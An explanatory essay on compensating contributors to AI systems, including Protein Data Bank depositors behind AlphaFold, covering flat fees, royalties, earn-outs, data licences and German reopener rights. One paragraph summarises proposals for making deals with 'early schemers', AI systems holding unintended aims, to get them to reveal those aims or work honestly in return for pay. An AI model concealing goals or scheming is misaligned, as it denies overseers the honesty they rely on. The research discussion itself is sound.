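# Compensating contributors to AI when the value of a contribution appears only later

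## Why some contributions cannot be priced when they are made

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from text, code, pictures, scientific measurements, hours of labelling and money that other people supply. A contributor is any person, group or country whose data, work, knowledge or money went into such a system. Most contributed before anyone knew what the systems would be able to do, and many before the systems existed. Compensating them means deciding whether they have a claim on what a system later earns, how large the claim is, and when to settle it. An ordinary buyer and seller can inspect the goods and agree on a price, but the event that gives an AI contribution most of its value may come decades after the contribution is made.

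### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. In 1971 structural biologists set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the shapes they have worked out. Deposit was voluntary at first. Some scientists did it to keep a safe copy of their results, and others to have them checked. From the end of the 1980s, journals began to require a deposit before publication. The archive held about 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014. Anyone may download them all for free, for any purpose.

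Each shape was expensive to find. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the way it scatters X-rays. Fortune (2020) reported an estimate by University of Toronto researchers of about 12 months and $120,000 per structure. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page of the American centre that helps run the archive, assumes $100,000 per structure, which puts the cost of redoing the whole collection above $20 billion.

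In November 2020 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, showed that its program AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape from its amino acids about as accurately as many experiments can measure it. AlphaFold learned from examples in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) put their number at about 170,000, roughly everything the archive then held. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the system from scratch in *OpenFold*, counted about 132,000 distinct structures. The lower figure is safer because *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports using only structures released by 30 April 2018.

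At $100,000 each, 132,000 structures come to $13.2 billion. Computing cost far less. Ahdritz and colleagues needed about 50,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, for one full training run. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is $100,000, the price of one structure. Salaries and failed attempts cost extra.

The money since then has gone to a small group. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared 5.5 million Swedish kronor, half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2021 Hassabis had also founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors. According to the trade news site BioSpace, the drugmaker Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront in January 2024 and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the work reached agreed stages. Novartis paid $37.5 million and promised up to $1.2 billion.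 Investors have put in $7.7 billion over three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). None of this is profit, and when it announced the latest $5 billion, Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still preparing its first drug candidates for clinical trials.

The depositors had no right to any of the money, since the archive puts no conditions on reuse. They did get free access to a collection of predicted structures, which *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports had grown from about 300,000 in 2021 to over 214 million. They have received less since then. The data statement of *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* also lists the archive's structures among that system's training data, but Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s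 exclusive new AI* reported in February 2026 that Isomorphic is keeping its newest and stronger model, IsoDDE, to itself.

If the depositors had kept a right to 1 percent of Isomorphic's receipts from Lilly and Novartis, their share of the $82.5 million upfront money would be $825,000, or about $6 for each of the 132,000 structures. If both companies pay every milestone, receipts will reach about $2.98 billion and the share will be about $226 per structure. Both amounts are far below what it cost to determine a structure. Nobody could have calculated either amount in 1971 or in 2018, and the second is still a guess.

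### How training sets the worth of an example

A model like AlphaFold is a mathematical formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, and the model's predictions are useless. In each training step, the model predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid chain. The training program compares the prediction with the shape a laboratory measured and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Jumper and colleagues did this for around 10 million samples, using the same proteins many times. No protein's structure is stored in the final parameters as a separate part that could be priced, because every example adjusted the same numbers.

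The worth of an example therefore depends on what else goes into the training, and much of that arrives later.

The clearest reason is that better methods can change the value of data after it is contributed. The first AlphaFold (2018) was trained on over 100,000 protein chains and reached a median accuracy of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ahdritz and colleagues trained the 2020 design on just 1,000 randomly chosen chains and reached 0.64. The test proteins differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, and models trained so briefly miss some rarer shapes. Still, the new design achieved about the same accuracy with 1,000 chains as the old one had with 100,000, though the chains themselves had not changed. In the same experiments, training on 10,000 chains brought accuracy above 0.81, against a peak of 0.83 for the full set, so the method that made the collection more valuable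 also made most individual chains in it dispensable.

A dataset's value also depends on what other people have contributed. Before AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, it searches several large databases for related proteins. Jumper and colleagues re-ran their test proteins with some of these databases left out. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale without a database called BFD, by 0.7 without another called MGnify, and by 6.1 without both. The usual measure of a contribution is its marginal value, the loss from removing it while keeping all the others. The marginal values of these two databases add up to only 1.1 points. Yet if MGnify had never existed, BFD's marginal value would have been 5.4 points (6.1 less 0.7) instead of 0.4, more than thirteen times as much for the same file.

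A contribution's value can also change with the computing power available. With a limited number of training steps, a developer can repeat a small collection often or a large one seldom. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) discusses a formula in which a sample's value depends on how often training repeats it, and so on the computing budget. The larger the budget, the more useful it is to add fresh data. A page of text from 1995 can therefore gain value in 2025 simply because chips have become cheaper.

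Pricing a contribution requires at least a rough estimate of the odds that it will be useful. Someone who labels images for a known product in 2026 can estimate what the labels are good for, so an ordinary fee may be enough. A crystallographer in 1975 could have quoted the cost of the experiment, but could not have estimated the odds of a use that nobody had yet imagined.

### Who contributes, and what they got

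Depositors of protein structures are an unusually well-documented group. The wider field of contributors looks like this:

- Authors, artists and programmers supplied much of the text, images and code, and mostly received nothing. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes widely used datasets such as CommonCrawl and LAION-5B, which rest on mass copying from the web, often without explicit consent or compensation. Programmers who released code under open-source licences had typically asked for credit and no money. Some publishers now sell licences, and some authors have gone to court over past use.
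- Users supply questions, corrections and ratings. Their payment is the service itself, often free, and the usual terms promise them no share of anything.
- Annotators and expert testers label data, write model answers and try to provoke failures. They earn a fee by the hour or the task, with no later claim. Rates vary enormously: the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The Protein Data Bank has its own version of this work, done by salaried staff who check every deposit, at about $420 a structure in the American centre in 2023.
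- Public science supplies measurements and methods. Scientists drew salaries and grants, and got publications and citations for their trouble.
- Early partners put in money or private data, and they come with lawyers. Isomorphic's investors hold shares, whose value rises with the company's. Its drug-company partners have contracts, and Isomorphic has built separate versions of its engine for work with them, drawing on different data.

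What each group received depended much more on its bargaining position at the time than on how much it contributed. Drug companies hold perhaps 100,000 or more structures of proteins bound to candidate drugs, which they never deposited. Isomorphic's director of machine learning told Nature that the company will try to license further data sources, so firms that kept their structures private have something to sell, unlike the laboratories that gave theirs away. The value of the private data is uncertain. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a rival open model, doubts that it was essential to IsoDDE's results.

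Since 2025 several writers have proposed treating AI systems as contributors too, since they might also do valuable work now and be owed payment later. The main reason is safety, because a system with aims its developer never intended might reveal them, or work honestly, if it expected a reward. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes this case for systems too weak to seize power on their own. Under the *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a system would stay safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would pay it afterwards if they could verify that it had complied and would spend the money acceptably. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies save all the data anyone would later need to work out fair compensation, which would help human contributors just as much. An AI system could not sue, however, if people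 broke their promise to pay. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises a 2024 argument by the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein for giving AI systems economic rights like those of companies. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes company rules instead, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the more basic questions of whether a model can want payment at all, and which entity, over what span of time, would be the other party.

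### Grounds for a claim

People who think contributors are owed more give quite different reasons, and the reason matters, because each one points to a different payee.

Desert is the most intuitive basis for compensation. The contributors helped make the model, so they deserve part of what it earns. But the crystallographer whose structure turned out to matter did no better work than the one whose structure did not, and DeepMind's researchers supplied the idea that made the difference. The experiments with small training sets strengthen this objection, since the model would have been nearly as good without almost any one depositor. Yet it could not have been built without the depositors as a group, so desert supports a group's claim much better than an individual's.

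Some arguments for compensation rest on consent. Someone who posts a drawing to show it to friends has not agreed to its use in training an image generator that competes with illustrators. Others reply that publishing a work invites people to learn from it, and that depositors in an archive open to every use have consented to every use. That seems right for the Protein Data Bank, even if consent to a use nobody could imagine is rather weak. It is much less convincing for scraped web pages, whose creators were never asked. But the first remedy for a breach of consent is the power to refuse, and money is a substitute only when it is too late to refuse.

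A third argument for compensation is that people will stop contributing if they are not paid. *From scraping to ethical sharing* reports industry leaders' warnings of "peak data", a shrinking supply of good human-made material alongside growing demand for expert data. The strongest reply is that paying for a finished contribution cannot cause it to be made, and that the Protein Data Bank grew without paying contributors. Journals' rules and scientific credit were enough, and laboratories were still adding roughly 10,000 X-ray structures a year between 2019 and 2024. Those incentives work for salaried scientists, but not for the drug companies, which kept their structures private, or for freelance writers who need the income. Paying for past work can also affect future supply if it persuades people that later promises of payment will be kept.

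Unjust enrichment is a legal doctrine under which someone who gains at another's expense, without a legal basis for keeping the gain, must give it back. DeepMind's gain from deposited structures came at nobody's expense, because the depositors still have them, and the archive's terms supply a legal basis. But a contributor does lose something when an AI system takes their customers. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, point to artists whose distinctive style a generator can imitate for almost nothing, and to news publishers whose readers no longer click through. They propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training on one's work, which would let copyright holders claim some of the revenue.

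The last argument for compensation is common ownership of knowledge. Every model draws on what generations of people wrote and discovered, much of it at public expense, so the public should share in the gains. But common knowledge is open to everyone, including companies, and the archive was meant to be open. The public had also benefited greatly before AlphaFold appeared, since the archive held structures for the targets of about 88 percent of the 171 new small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2018. Taxes on profits bring in more. These points don't settle the case of a firm that uses shared knowledge and then keeps what it builds private, as Isomorphic has with IsoDDE. Even then, the claim belongs to the public as a whole and doesn't entitle individual crystallographers to payment.

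One objection to all five grounds is that a contributor who received the going rate is owed nothing more. The buyer carried the risk, and buyers don't ask annotators to refund their wages when a model fails. An example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 datasets, knowing that one will prove to be worth $1 million and the rest nothing, but not which one. The datasets are worth $1,000 each on average, so at that price the sellers together receive the full value. If the owner of the valuable dataset can then demand another $500,000, the developer has paid $1.5 million for $1 million of value. Next time it will offer $500 per dataset, because the right to a later payment lowers what it can pay up front.

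This objection holds only if the going rate reflects the odds of success, and often it does not. An annotator's wage reflects what other local jobs pay. Web authors were paid nothing and never agreed to that. If neither side imagined the success, the price could not have included it. Wages do adjust for people who are still working. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the pay of workers whom AI production needs rises with AI's productivity, because other industries have to compete for them, while the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls in absolute terms. But a higher wage next year does not help a writer whose text a developer copied once, years ago, and that writer may well be in the group whose pay falls. The objection is strongest for informed professionals who sold into a competitive market, and weak for people who were never in a market.

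### Before, during and after

Whatever the ground, the parties can set the amount at different moments.

An ex ante price is one the parties set before anyone knows the value of the contribution. Lilly's $45 million payment to Isomorphic is an example, because Isomorphic keeps the money whether or not the work produces a drug.

With a contingent payment, the parties agree on a formula early, and later events determine the amount. The same contract includes contingent milestone payments of up to $1.7 billion, and Lilly owes none of that if the research fails. Lilly and Isomorphic could therefore sign without agreeing on how likely success was.

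The amount of an ex post payment is decided after the value has appeared. The Nobel committee, for example, rewarded what AlphaFold had already done, and nothing obliged it to pay. Settlements with authors over books that developers have already used are also ex post payments, but developers make them under threat of a court judgment.

Some deals that benefit both sides are possible only while neither knows how things will turn out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about very large agreements over a future with far more capable AI, but it also holds for small ones. A young company short of cash may gladly give a data supplier 1 percent of future revenue in exchange for a lower fee today. Once the revenue has arrived, the company has nothing to gain by offering a share of it.

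## Fixing the price before, during or after

Suppose a developer wants to train on one contributor's archive, which has a 90 percent chance of earning the developer nothing, a 9 percent chance of earning it $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of earning it $10 million. The expected earnings are $109,000, of which $100,000 comes from the 1 percent case. The two sides agree that 5 percent is a fair share for the contributor, but they still have to choose when to fix the amount.

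The parties can fix the price before training, as a flat fee of $5,450, which is 5 percent of the average. They can agree on a contingent payment of 5 percent of whatever the archive earns, or combine half the flat fee with half the contingent payment. Or they can wait until the income has arrived and let an arbitrator decide. In the table below, the arbitrator also awards 5 percent, but the contributor's lawyers cost $30,000, so a $5,000 claim would not be worth bringing.

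| What the archive earns | Chance | Flat fee | 5 percent share | $2,725 plus 2.5 percent | Later settlement, less legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | $5,450 | $0 | $2,725 | $0 |
| $100,000 | 9% | $5,450 | $5,000 | $5,225 | $0 |
| $10 million | 1% | $5,450 | $500,000 | $252,725 | $470,000 |
| Average for the contributor | | $5,450 | $5,450 | $5,450 | $4,700 |
| Sure sum that a contributor with no savings would take instead | | $5,450 | about $180 | about $3,400 | about $47 |

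Calculating the last row requires a measure of how cautious the contributor is about risk. Economists use a utility function, which converts money into satisfaction. With square-root utility, $10,000 gives twice the satisfaction of $2,500. The 5 percent share then gives an average satisfaction of 0.09 × √5,000 + 0.01 × √500,000, or about 13.4, the same as a sure $180. So a contributor with no other wealth would accept $180 for a claim worth $5,450 on average, or about a thirtieth of its average value.

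### When a flat fee is better

If both sides know these odds, any flat fee between $180 and $5,450 leaves both better off than the share does. The firm buys many archives, so it can treat the $5,450 as an ordinary cost, while the contributor has only one archive and a 90% chance of getting nothing from a share. The wide range is also a danger to the contributor, because a firm that knows how badly they need money can offer $200 and expect them to accept.

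Savings greatly raise the price the same cautious person would want for the share, to about $2,800 with $50,000 in the bank and about $4,600 with $500,000. Pooling also helps. If 1,000 contributors pool their shares and the archives succeed or fail independently, each member's slice is worth about $5,300 for sure. But archives that trained the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so a pool has to span many products to protect its members.

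Formal models mostly favor fixing the price in advance. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a music platform that can pay each creator a fixed fee, a royalty or both. A platform that cares only about profit pays a fixed fee and no royalty, because a risk-averse creator would want extra money to accept an uncertain royalty, and the platform would get nothing in return for it. *Selling Training Data* (2026) studies a seller who can't tell how much new data would add to the private data a buyer already holds. Even so, under some conditions a single posted price earns the seller as much as any menu of datasets and prices.

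### When a share is better

Suppose the contributor has $50,000 in savings and puts the chance of the $10 million outcome at 3 percent, while the firm puts it at 1 percent. The firm won't pay more than $5,450 in cash. The 5 percent share is worth about $7,700 to this contributor but costs the firm only $5,450 by its own estimate, so the two can sign without settling who is right, like Lilly and Isomorphic. A share is less likely to bridge the disagreement when the contributor can't afford the risk. A contributor with no savings would have to put the chance at about 9.5 percent to prefer the share to $5,450 in cash.

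The firm may also know more than the contributor. Suppose its engineers have run tests and put the chance of the $10 million outcome at 5 percent. The archive is then worth $509,000 on average, and a fair fee would be $25,450. A contributor who knows only the public odds will accept $5,450, which is $20,000 less than the fair fee. The 5 percent share pays $25,450 on average whether or not the contributor has heard about the tests. A firm with good test results therefore has a reason to push for a flat fee, and its insistence on one may be a sign that it expects the archive to be worth more than the public odds suggest.

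Royalties also suit buyers who are short of cash. A start-up that wants a hundred such archives needs $545,000 for flat fees before it has earned anything. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends royalties for buyers in this position, and for buyers who are unsure how their model will turn out. The contributor then becomes like an investor, and loses everything if the start-up goes bankrupt. Firms are much more willing to promise a share of unlikely large profits than to pay cash, and windfall clauses are based on the same idea.

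Contributors also bargain from a weak position, so in practice a flat fee is seldom 5 percent of the average. A contributor who spent five hours on the archive and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere will accept $250, and if others offer similar archives, the firm need not pay more. Competition can push down a percentage share too, so a share doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it does give contributors one number to defend together. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) describe how journalists at Le Monde used their union to obtain 25 percent of the newspaper's AI licensing revenue.

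### What a share costs to run

A flat fee takes one payment, but with a share the firm must count the archive's income every year, and the contributor must trust the count or check it. If each yearly statement costs $100 and the contract lasts ten years, administration costs $1,000, almost a fifth of the average payment, and nine times in ten there will have been no income to count.

The harder problem is estimating what the archive earned. Zhang and colleagues score how well an estimate of a creator's contribution tracks the true contribution, normally from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). If a platform wants payment to follow contribution, their formula sets the royalty rate at that score divided by the creator's aversion to risk. A creator with a risk aversion of 2 and estimates that score 0.4 should get a 20 percent royalty, and the rest as a fixed fee. They tested real estimation methods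 on an audio model with 22 creators' catalogues and on a melody model with 100. In the audio tests, two methods could rank creators similarly and still give estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. For 6 of the 22 creators, one method's estimates moved in the opposite direction from the true contribution. With estimates that poor, the fixed fee came out best for nearly all creators.

A share also changes how the firm behaves, and not always as the contributor expects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells pictures by a stronger and a weaker creator beside AI pictures trained on both. If the platform pays nothing for training, it keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for the weaker creator to go on selling, because otherwise she would leave and take her data with her. Once she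 also receives a share of the AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of human-made pictures, buyers move to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before, and her sales fall to zero. Both creators end up with more money, while buyers are worse off. This result suits a contributor who only wants income, but not one who wants to go on working as a photographer.

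### Outcomes nobody can list

So far both sides could name the three possible outcomes, but the laboratories that deposited protein structures in 1971 could not have foreseen AlphaFold. In the 1980s and 1990s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts, which are contracts that don't cover every future event. *AI and the law* (2024) uses the example of a man buying a used van to explain why such contracts are normal. He can pay a lawyer to provide for every possible fault, or save the fee and risk a dispute later. He will stop adding clauses when the next one would cost more than the disputes it would prevent. The parties in the archive example would stop early, because eighteen hours of drafting at $300 an hour would use up the whole average value of the 5 percent share.

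Grossman, Hart and Moore argued that when something happens that the contract does not cover, the owner of the asset decides what to do, and that this power is the main thing ownership confers. Suppose the contributor holds 5 percent of the income from licensing the model, and the firm decides to keep the model in-house and design its own drugs with it. The contract did not list this fourth outcome, so the decision belongs to the firm as the model's owner, and the contributor gets nothing. A contributor can keep some control by licensing the archive for two or three years instead of selling it, because the parties then have to agree again when they know more. Only a later decision can respond to an event nobody foresaw, and the parties need to settle in advance who will make it, whether through a renewal, an arbitrator or a legal right to raise the price.

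Setting the price later can lead to what economists call hold-up. One side spends money that is useful only in this deal, and the other side then demands better terms because that money can't be recovered. Suppose the developer must spend $60,000 to build a product around the archive, and the product would bring in $109,000 on average. If the contributor will be able to demand half of the income afterwards, the developer keeps only $54,500 on average and won't start. If they agree on 5 percent in advance, it keeps $103,550 and goes ahead. Hold-up can also hurt the contributor. Someone may spend $3,000 putting the archive into a format that only one developer uses, and that developer may then offer $500.

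Which side is more exposed depends on whether the developer still needs the contributor after delivery. A contributor who withdraws an archive after a model has trained on it takes away little until the next training run, because the model keeps what it learned. A news publisher is in a stronger position because the developer also needs its future articles.

Data are also hard to sell because buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that it is worse for data than for most goods, because inspection lets the buyer make a perfect copy. If sellers refuse inspection, buyers will offer only an average price, so owners of the best information will leave the market, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains.

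Suppose the hundred owners in the example each know what their archive is worth, but the developer does not. If the developer offers everyone the average, $109,000, the owner of the $10 million archive refuses. If the developer then offers the average of the other 99, about $9,100, the nine owners of $100,000 archives refuse too, and only the worthless archives are left for sale. A 5 percent share avoids this without the developer having to inspect the archives, because the owner of a worthless archive gains nothing by accepting it.

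There are technical remedies too. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that software agents inspect the information inside sealed, tamper-proof hardware and release it only in return for payment, with a cap on the agents' spending in case they make mistakes. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) suggests training small models on samples and extrapolating the gain to the full dataset. Either could help a developer price an archive for the methods it uses now, but not for designs invented later, as AlphaFold's was.

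### How contingent payments have worked for drugs and company sales

Drug companies have used contingent payments for decades, because most drug candidates fail and nobody knows in advance which ones will. A company that licenses a candidate usually pays a sum upfront, then milestones (fixed amounts due on events such as a successful trial or an approval), and finally royalties, a percentage of sales. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which tracks more than 200 life-science deals, found that 73 percent of licences in 2025 were exclusive and carried royalties. The median early-stage deal had a total value of $470 million, but upfront payments made up only 3.7 percent of the value of such deals, up from 1.5 percent a year before. Lilly's contract with Isomorphic is similar, with about 2.6 percent upfront.

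Buyers of companies use an earn-out, a part of the price that sellers receive only if the business later meets agreed targets. SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after such deals, reports in *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) that 24 percent of the 2025 sales of private companies outside the life sciences included an earn-out, compared with 17 percent from 2014 to 2022. In a sample of 100 deals with earn-outs, sellers had received some of the money in 59, but only 21 percent of the maximum dollars. S&P Global (2025) counted $51.32 billion of private equity and venture fund exits that included an earn-out in the ten months to October 2025, and warned that the funds will probably never collect the full amount.

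Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* reports on 609 drug milestones that had come due by mid-2025. Sellers collected $6.5 billion on 136 of them and missed 443, worth $27.4 billion. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports that most of the money went to the ten best deals.

These figures do not show that buyers cheat. In the archive example, the 5 percent share has a maximum of $500,000 but an average of $5,450, so an honest firm pays about 1 percent of the headline figure over many deals. The same BioSpace report ties $12.1 billion of missed payments to the results of late-stage trials, which depend mostly on whether the drug works. The record does show that a contributor should ignore the words "up to", and should expect a few winners to collect most of the money wherever value is as uneven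 as it is in AI.

A contingent value right gives shareholders of a publicly traded company the same kind of claim. When the company is bought, they receive cash for their shares and a right to more if, for example, a regulator approves the company's drug. Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026) found these rights in 19 of 116 large biopharma takeovers since 2015, and in roughly a quarter to a third of such takeovers each year since 2023. Of the 30 rights with known outcomes in Cleary Gottlieb's *Contingent Value Rights (CVRs) in Pharmaceutical Deals* (2024), 4 had paid in full, 6 in part and 20 nothing. Investors seem to expect this, as BioCentury's *CVRs heavily discounted in biopharma M&A deals* (2025) found that after a takeover announcement the target's shares trade much closer to the price without the right than to the price with it.

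The disputes over these payments show how the theory of incomplete contracts works out in court:

- Shire bought SARcode in 2013 and agreed to pay more if its eye drug met certain goals in one named study. That study missed a goal, other studies met it, and regulators approved the drug. A Delaware court held that the sellers were owed nothing. Novartis later bought the drug for $3.4 billion.
- Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay the former owners of Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for approval by one named regulatory route. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to extend that promise to another route, which cost the sellers about $300 million. It did uphold most of their $1 billion award, for fraud and for breaking a promise to give the robots priority.
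- Bristol Myers Squibb promised Celgene's shareholders about $6.4 billion if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came about 36 days late, and nothing was due. The holders say the company did not work hard enough, and the case was still running in 2026.

In all three cases the buyer controlled the work on which the payment depended. Sellers therefore ask for an efforts clause, which obliges the buyer to try to meet the conditions for payment. Ten of the 19 agreements that Gibson Dunn studied also forbid the buyer to count the payment as a reason for trying less, and three contain no duty to try. An AI developer that owes 5 percent of the income from one archive has a similar reason to replace it with another on which it owes nothing. Shareholders can fight such conduct because they have trustees and large sums at stake. Cleary Gottlieb found audit rights in 36 of 65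 deals, but using them usually requires holders of 35 percent of the payment rights to act together. An audit would cost too much for one contributor with a $5,000 claim.

### What AI companies pay for work

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports a median rate for data workers of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 rates advertised on 5 December. The job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that pay can differ widely for the same kind of work. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

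As *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) observes, a firm that pays by the hour agrees to buy everything the worker produces in that time. The firm therefore bears the risk that the data prove useless. Four hours at $50 pays $200, which is more than the $180 a contributor with no savings would accept for the 5 percent share, so a person who needs rent money can reasonably prefer the wage.

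The worker still bears the risk that the work will stop. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about professionals who train AI to do their jobs, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. After losing content-marketing work to AI, she answered an advertisement for copywriting that paid from $45 an hour. It led her to Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Nobody had told her whose model she was training. Investors had meanwhile valued Mercor at $10 billion. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates among those who do this work, and people in that position take the offered rate.

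Laboratory staff get a salary and shares in the company. A share grant is a contingent payment with the widest possible base, since its value depends on everything the firm does, and nobody has to work out which employee's idea earned what. The salary makes the risk bearable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts came from its rising share price, which increased the value of notes that convert into shares. Employees who hold shares gain from the same rise. Their shares also carry votes, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust that helps to govern the company. In the terms of Grossman, Hart and Moore, they have a say in cases that no contract foresaw. Katya has no shares and no such say, and it would be hard to give her the same arrangement for two days of work. A cash bonus tied to the company's value would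 be simpler.

### What AI companies pay for data

Most data licences have fixed fees. Jia and colleagues collected 73 public deals and found only six that mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. Of those six, one had a published amount, $2,500. The deals without revenue sharing had disclosed payments of $677.3 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, looking at 24 major deals, found seven that pay the original creators anything. They give these prices:

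| Licence | Price | What reaches the creators |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | nothing for its journalists |
| Reddit to Google | $60 million a year | nothing for users |
| Dotdash Meredith to OpenAI | $16 million a year | not reported |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title | half to the author |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 a track | direct payment |
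| Video footage | $1 to $4 a minute | direct payment |

Jia and colleagues write that, as far as outsiders can tell, the news contracts have no terms that raise the fee with use, retraining or later revenue. A shorter contract partly makes up for this by letting the publisher renegotiate sooner. The Associated Press signed for two years and could ask for more when the term ended, while News Corp fixed its price for five, a long time in this industry. An author who took $2,500 for a HarperCollins title made the choice in the first column of the table at the start of this section without knowing the odds.

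Newer deals lean towards variable fees. The Internet Licensing Collective offers publishers payment for content used in AI search (Guaglione 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Google has a scheme that pays by the value of the content, though some critics are sceptical of it (Davies and Guaglione 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Publishers still sign longer contracts, such as Condé Nast's multi-year deal with Meta (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Lawsuits can also end in contracts, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

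*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them. One likely reason is that a fee per use is easy to calculate when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question, because the operator can record which article it used. Nobody can yet reliably track the use of a page that a model learned from two years ago. Fees for use therefore favour publishers who produce something new every day, and an essayist whose work was used only for training earns nothing from them.

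## Contract terms that reopen the price after success

A reopener is a contract term or legal right that lets a contributor raise an agreed price if the contribution turns out to be worth far more. Copyright law in several places gives such a right to a novelist who sold a manuscript cheaply before it became a bestseller, and British and Japanese patent law give employed inventors a similar claim. An essayist who sold a text for AI training at a flat fee, and then saw the model succeed, is in much the same position as the novelist.

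Authors have four such rights that a drafter can study:

| Right | Who may claim | What they must show | Who discloses income | Time limits | Waiver in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 32a | Authors who granted a right of use | A fee far below a fair share of the income | The contract partner, yearly | General limitation rules | Void |
| Germany, sections 31a and 32c | The same authors | A type of use unknown at signing | The contract partner announces the new use | Three months to revoke | Void |
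| EU directive, Article 20 | Authors and performers, but not programmers | Pay disproportionately low against later revenue | The contract partner, at least yearly | Left to member states | Unenforceable |
| United States, section 203 | Authors or their heirs, but not for works made for hire | Only that 35 years have passed | Nobody | A five-year window, with notice 2 to 10 years ahead | Void |

### Germany's bestseller claim

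Section 32 of the German Copyright Act lets an author require the other side to raise a fee that was not fair by the customs of the trade when the contract was signed. A flat fee must give the author a fair share of the total income that the parties could expect at that time. If they expected little, a low fee meets this standard, however much the work earns later.

Under Section 32a, in the English text published by the German Federal Ministry of Justice, an author may demand a change to the contract if the fee proves disproportionately low compared with the proceeds and benefits from the work. This applies whether or not the parties could have foreseen the success.

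The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, set out the method in BGH's *Das Boot III* (2021):

1. Find the fee that the parties agreed for the rights the defendant actually used. If a flat fee paid for both labour and rights, all of it counts.
2. Find the defendant's income and other benefits from the work. The starting point is gross revenue, and costs matter only at the last step.
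3. Decide what fee would have been fair, looking back with knowledge of that income. Judges may borrow a percentage from a union agreement in the same trade.
4. Compare the two fees. If the agreed fee is only half the fair one, the disproportion is large enough, and a smaller gap can suffice in some circumstances.

An author whose claim succeeds receives the whole fair fee, so a small difference in that fee near the threshold can greatly change the payment. Suppose an illustrator sold a picture for €1,000. If a fair fee in hindsight is €1,900, the claim may well fail. If it is €2,100, the claim succeeds and the illustrator receives another €1,100.

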